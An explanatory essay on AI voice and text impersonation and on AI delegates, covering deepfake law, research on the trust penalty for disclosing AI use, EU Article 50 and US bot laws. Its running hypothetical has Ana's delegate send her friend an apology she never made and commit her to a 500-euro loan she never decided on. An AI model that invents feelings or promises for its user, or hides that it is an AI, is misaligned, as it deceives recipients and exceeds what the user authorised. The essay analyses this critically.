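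According to S&P Global (2026), the NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would give everyone a federal right over their voice and visual likeness and let them sue over unauthorised AI replicas. Platforms would be liable if they hosted a replica knowing that the person had not consented, with exceptions for some protected speech. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026).

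Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked an attempt on 30 September to pass the bill without a formal vote, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, worried that it could apply to satire or the AI images that Trump shares. Marsha Blackburn, its main sponsor, answered that it posed no threat to free speech and targeted scams that would clearly be illegal offline. The Senate can still hold a formal vote, but the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

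Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The censorship worry is reasonable, since a platform that fears liability has a reason to remove lawful parodies too. But the bill's narrow scope matters more for undisclosed impersonation. It protects only voices and faces, so it would have helped Eiswert but would give Epstein no claim over an e-mail.

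| Legal route | The recipient | The represented person |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Can sue for money lost | Usually has no claim, because the impostor took nothing from them |
| FTC Impersonation Rule | May get a refund if the impostor posed as a government or business | Gets nothing |
| Right of publicity | Gets nothing | Can sue over commercial use |
| Defamation | Gets nothing | Can sue if the false words harmed their reputation |
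| California's impersonation statute | Can sue over a loss | Can sue over a loss |
| NO FAKES Act, if it passes | Gets nothing | Could sue over a replica of their voice or face |

All these lawsuits need a defendant, but the State Department could describe Rubio's impostor only as an "unknown actor". Eiswert's impostor was identified as Darien, a colleague with a grudge, but the conviction was for disrupting school operations, not for what Darien did to Eiswert. Eiswert also sued the school system. Law & Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'* reports his claim that the recording had permanently harmed his reputation, and its headline refers to his complaint that his employer would not publicly correct the record. The Baltimore Banner reports that the parties settled on undisclosed terms, so there is no ruling on whether an employer has to do so.

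### Whether a denial works

A denial is poor evidence when it is all the audience has, because a guilty person would deny the words too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parents who heard the Pikesville clip were 90% sure it was real. They expect an innocent principal to deny it every time and a guilty one to deny it 95% of the time. After the denial, the probability they should give to the clip being real is

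(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.895.

Eiswert's true statement would have lowered listeners' confidence that the recording was real by only half a percentage point, to 89.5%. A forensic specialist's finding that it was AI-generated would lower that to about 32%, if the specialist detects AI in 90% of fakes and wrongly reports it in 5% of real recordings. But a forensic report takes time, and people have made up their minds by then. Familiarity with cloned voices makes an honest denial more plausible, but it also gives an excuse to people who did say something terrible.

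Even people who accept a correction may not go back to their earlier opinion. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read that paint and gas cylinders in a storeroom had caused a warehouse fire, and later that the storeroom had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction and still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation.

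Evidence is mixed on whether a correction repairs a person's reputation. Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) reports that people thought less of a politician after reading a damaging falsehood, even when they read and believed a correction immediately. By contrast, Ullrich Ecker and Arrienne Rodricks found in *Do False Allegations Persist?* (2020) that a retracted allegation no longer affected participants' reported impressions of the accused person. The experiments used different materials, and together they suggest that lasting damage to a reputation is possible but far from inevitable.

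Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky came closest to studying false attribution by AI. They showed people deepfake videos in which a person appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants were warned that the video was fake, and many of those who believed the warning still let the confession influence their judgement of guilt. The participants were judging strangers, and so were most of the people who shared the Pikesville clip.

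At the sentencing, Judge Jan Marshall Alexander said it was clear that Eiswert hadn't made the recording, but predicted that a "good section of the community" would always see him differently. The prediction is an informed guess, as nobody appears to have surveyed the parents. Eiswert's employer, at least, was prepared to trust him with pupils again and appointed him to another school.

Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that a denial corrects such a lie better if it also explains where the false message came from. "I never said that" removes one explanation without offering another, while "my athletic director made it, and police have traced the account" provides a replacement. Likewise, Ana would do better to show Ben that somebody had logged into her account from another country than just to insist that she hadn't written the message.

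She might also find it easier than Epstein to reach the recipients. If a stranger who used her account left the messages there, she could see who had received them and write to each person. The e-mails in Epstein's name came from an address he didn't control, so he can answer the authors who contact his office but has no list of those who don't.

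## Does disclosure solve the problem?

Ana could have avoided much of this trouble by telling Ben that software answers some of her messages. He would have known who was writing and could have decided how seriously to take an apology. Critics of hidden delegates usually want this disclosure, and defenders can accept it because Ana could still use the software.

But people think less of someone who lets an AI write for them, so honest users who disclose it lose some respect. A stranger who has broken into Ana's account won't label the messages at all. A disclosure rule could therefore burden the people who do the least harm without stopping those who do the most.

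### The price of telling Ben

Zhu and Molnar point out that senders who know about the disclosure penalty are "motivated to conceal" their use of AI. Their averages for Alex's e-mail give a rough idea of how strong that motive is. A sender who discloses gets an average impression of −0.94. One who conceals gets 0.43, unless the recipient finds out, in which case the impression drops to some value *D*. If *q* is the chance of discovery, concealing gives the better average result when

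(1 − *q*) × 0.43 + *q* × *D* > −0.94,

or, rearranged,

*q* < 1.37 / (0.43 − *D*).

Nobody in the experiment caught Alex hiding anything, so every value of *D* below is an assumption.

| Assumed impression after discovery (*D*) | Concealing pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| −0.94, no worse than disclosing | 100% |
| −1.5 | 71% |
| −2 | 56% |
| −3 | 40% |

If discovery hurts the sender's ratings no more than disclosure does, the sender loses nothing by staying quiet. Even if *D*, the effect of discovery, were −3, the sender would do better to conceal the AI unless the recipient had a good chance of finding out, and people are poor at detecting AI. To deter a sender with only a 10% chance of being discovered, *D* would have to be about −13, which ratings on a 7-point scale could hardly produce.

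Keeping a delegate secret is riskier when it writes for months than when it writes one birthday message. If each message has an independent 2% chance of giving the delegate away, the chance of discovery after 60 messages is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. However, Ana enjoys Ben's good opinion until he finds out, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

The formula also leaves out Ana's option of writing to Ben herself. People who knew that Alex had written the e-mail gave an average of 0.39. If Ana had to disclose the delegate, she would be choosing between 0.39 for writing the apology herself and −0.94 for delegating it. She would probably write it herself and let the software move her dentist's appointment. This may be the best argument for a disclosure norm, because the penalty would discourage people from delegating the messages that recipients most want them to write.

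This calculation includes only Ana's reputation, not Ben's interest in knowing the truth. A friend who cared about that interest might tell him even if it hurt their own reputation.

### Being found out

In their 2025 article *The Transparency Dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona compared admitting AI use with being found out. People trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI at work. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell further when somebody else exposed the user, for example with an AI detector. Schilke called such exposure the worst possible outcome for trust.

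If the same holds for messages like Alex's, *D* is lower than −0.94 and concealment is a gamble. The study doesn't show how much lower, because it measured trust at work and not impressions of Alex. It also doesn't show what happens if the user confesses late. Ben might take the news better from Ana than from a mutual friend, but that is a guess.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that the AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a newsletter from the journal that published the study, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A law that makes everyone disclose would therefore not spare honest users this loss of trust, but if their rivals obeyed it, honest users would no longer be at a disadvantage for disclosing.

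In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosure lowers trust. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment with imagined situations and repeated it. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. The person then seemed less committed to the work and less authentic, and trust fell. They warn that this can reward concealment and penalise people who follow the rules, even when their work is equally good.

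If people lose trust because AI use seems unusual, the loss might shrink as AI use becomes normal. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade, but suggests that it could be smaller in workplaces where people accept AI. This is more plausible for a sales report than for an apology, because even if AI delegates become common, Ben will still know that Ana gave him no thought when her delegate apologised.

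The same article suggests that the threat of exposure could make people obey a mandatory policy if an employer enforced it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. That might work in an office, though it risks false accusations. Ben is unlikely to run birthday messages through a detector, and doing so would damage the friendship.

Recipients still say they want disclosure. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a text in favour of remote work, presented as a work e-mail or social media post by someone called JT. They told some participants that JT had written it alone, some that JT had used AI to refine it, and others that an AI had written it without JT's oversight. This last version is closer to Ana's autonomous message than Alex's e-mail was. Participants thought disclosing AI use was important, but they trusted the text less when AI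 was involved.

Sahebi and colleagues call this a "disclosure paradox" because it gives senders a reason to hide what recipients want to know. Recipients aren't necessarily being inconsistent. A shopper who insists that shops label horse meat and then refuses to buy it may have wanted the label in order to avoid the meat.

The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports a study in which 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds said they preferred the detailed disclosure, but it was the only one that lowered trust. Most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to open it for more information. Messaging apps could copy that design with a short label that Ben could tap for details. But the study was small and covered only news, and a one-line label may preserve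 trust only because it gives readers so little information.

### What Ben needs to know

The birthday message can give Ben three false beliefs: that Ana is there writing to him, that she has felt awful and has thought about his plan, and that she has decided to lend him 500 euros. Different kinds of disclosure correct different beliefs. Having Ana approve each message also prevents some of the errors, even though it discloses nothing.

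| Arrangement | Belief that Ana is there | Belief about her feelings | Belief about her promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label reading "written by AI" | Partly corrected, since Ben may think she read the message | Weakened | Not corrected |
| One notice to all her friends | Corrected in general, but not for any particular message | Weakened, even for messages she wrote | Corrected only if the notice covers promises |
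| Named assistant that speaks as itself | Corrected | Corrected, unless it invents feelings for her | Corrected only if it says it must ask her |
| Approval by Ana, with no disclosure | She has read the message, but Ben thinks she wrote it | True only if she deletes what is false | True |

Recipients see a label with the message it describes, which is an advantage. Khadpe and colleagues found that a label weakened John's apology as evidence of warmth, so Ben should read less into "I've felt awful". The label helps much less with the loan, because Ben could still reasonably suppose that Ana decided to offer him the money and asked a chatbot to phrase it. A better label would be "Ana's AI wrote and sent this message, and she hasn't read it."

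A standing notice is less trouble. Ana could tell her friends once that a delegate sometimes answers for her. But Ben would then have to wonder about every message, including hers. Suppose he knows that the delegate writes half of them. By Zhu and Molnar's weighted average, each message would leave him with an impression of

0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × (−0.94) ≈ −0.28.

With reliable labels, he would rate Ana at 0.39 for her own messages and −0.94 for the delegate's. On this model her average rating is −0.28 under either arrangement, but with labels she gets full credit for a letter she spends an evening on. In practice the notice would probably lower her rating less and protect Ben less, because people seem to forget about AI unless something reminds them.

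Perhaps nobody will need a notice if everyone starts to expect AI delegates. Tunguz (2026), in *Is This Tomasz's Agent?*, describes getting e-mails that begin "Hi, Tomasz or Tomasz's agent." Tunguz is an investor who writes a lot about AI, so his correspondents are not typical. One of his friends sends voice memos instead of texts, "so you know it's actually me", but Tunguz notes that software can clone a voice from thirty seconds of audio.

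When a delegate introduces itself, as Scientific American's Cy did, Ben knows who is writing, but the delegate can still mislead him. If Ana never apologized, "Ana is so sorry she missed your birthday" is as false from an announced assistant as from one posing as her. Disclosure might even make the loan more believable, since people expect assistants to have instructions. The assistant should tell Ben that it will ask Ana about the money, and then ask her.

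Ana's approval works best for the promise, because she actually decides to make it. It helps less with the apology. She might leave in "I've felt awful all week" because it sounds nice, and Ben would still think she had found the words herself. Alex's readers clearly didn't think sending a text was the same as writing it.

Ana can use different arrangements for different tasks. A named assistant could handle her appointments, but the apology is hard to delegate under any arrangement.

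### What teachers think a disclosure reveals

Teachers face a similar problem when they use AI to write to pupils and parents. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, a November 2026 study from Punjab, Pakistan, draws on interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student. The researchers asked them to imagine one teacher who edits AI-drafted feedback on a weak essay and another who checks a quiz that AI helped to mark, and to say whether each should tell the students about the AI.

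The teachers disagreed, mostly because they expected students to draw different conclusions. One said, "I would always tell my students that I used AI," because students recognised such text. Another expected students, if told, to dismiss the feedback as entirely AI-generated, but was willing to disclose AI marking based on a rubric, a written list of marking criteria, because the teacher could explain the method. A third would disclose AI use in assessment but not in welcome notes and other personal remarks meant to show care, which are the messages where Ben would most want to know about it.

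The student cared whether the teacher had read the work. They accepted AI wording if it expressed the teacher's own judgement, but not feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading. Discovering undisclosed AI use would be a reason to seek help from somebody else.

The researchers conclude that people treat disclosure as information about whether the teacher reviewed the work. A label that mentions only AI leaves out that review. The researchers propose that software record what the teacher checked and changed, then draft a statement for the teacher to confirm. The statement could name, for example, the rubric the teacher used and the comments the teacher rewrote.

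This is a sensible idea, but nobody has tested whether it preserves trust. Schilke and Reimann's experiments give some reason for doubt, since mentioning human review didn't prevent the loss of trust. A specific statement might preserve trust better than a vague assurance. The evidence from recipients in Punjab comes from a single student, and the researchers didn't interview any parents.

For friends, the study suggests a more useful disclosure than "written by AI". Ana could tell Ben, "I had help with the wording, but I read your plan and I'm worried about the rent." He would then know that the opinion was hers. She couldn't honestly say this about a message an AI wrote and sent on its own. She would have to say, "I haven't read your plan or this message." Ben most needs to know this, but Ana would be very reluctant to tell him.

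### The European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name (the "provider") to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The only general exception is for cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, and it is not obvious when an AI passes for Ana in her own account.

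The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to AI agents, including those that manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a company can't predict whether its agent will contact people, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But on this reading, a company breaks the law if it sells a delegate designed to write to Ben as Ana without telling him it is an AI.

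The duty to disclose falls on providers, not on Ana. The Act also exempts people from users' duties when they use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission adds that this exemption doesn't release the provider, so the company behind a private person's delegate still has the duty.

It also treats approved and autonomous messages differently. A company needn't build in a disclosure for text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent, but this exemption doesn't apply just because a human could step in. If a service mixes AI and human replies, it has to disclose which replies are the AI's. That seems to rule out a single notice at the start of a thread in which Ana and her delegate take turns.

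A duty on providers partly answers the objection about dishonest users, because the disclosure doesn't depend on the user's honesty. If a stranger got into Ana's account and used a compliant agent, the agent would tell Ben that it was an AI. But the stranger could choose a program that doesn't comply with the law, or paste text from a chatbot into the conversation. The duty doesn't apply to pasted text, because the AI isn't interacting with Ben directly.

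Article 50 is harder to apply to hobbyists. Free, open-source systems must comply with it, although separate components that aren't AI systems themselves are exempt. Someone who programs a delegate for their own use might count as its provider, because the definition includes individuals and the private exemption covers only the duties of users. The guidelines give the example of an organisation that builds a system for itself, but it's unclear whether a regulator would treat Ana's home-made delegate the same way.

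Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video so that machines can detect it. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that watermark detection must work across systems from 2 February 2027. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* makes clear that the extra time never applied to the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Both the marking duty and the duty to inform people are therefore in force in December 2026.

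A machine-readable mark helps Ben only if his phone detects it and shows him a notice. Even then, he would learn that an AI had generated the text, but not whether Ana had read it.

Another part of Article 50 requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. A manager who uses an AI clone of their own voice to phone staff would probably have to tell them it's a clone. Ana could use a clone of her voice to phone Ben for private reasons without breaching that part, although the provider's duty to inform him would still apply. The corresponding rule for text covers only text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, so it doesn't apply to private messages.

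Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Large companies therefore have a strong reason to comply. But regulators can't easily see what a delegate writes in a private chat, and Ben won't complain, since he has never suspected that he is dealing with an AI.

### American bot laws

American states have mostly regulated bots that deal with customers or voters. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law defines a bot as an automated account that acts almost entirely without a person, so an account that Ana also uses herself may not qualify. Her apology and loan offer also don't involve a sale. The sale of her car comes closer to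 what the law covers, but the law requires an intent to mislead the buyer, and she didn't know about the message.

Two other states had disclosure laws for businesses by the end of 2025. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must disclose it unprompted in some high-risk conversations. Maine forbids businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they tell the consumer that it isn't. California and New York also require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but those rules protect the person using the chatbot.

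As enacted, none of these laws requires Ana or the maker of her delegate to tell Ben who wrote the birthday message. Laws against fraud and impersonation may apply if a stranger sent it, but they don't help Ben if Ana set up the delegate herself. If he lived in California, he would have to rely on Ana to tell him.
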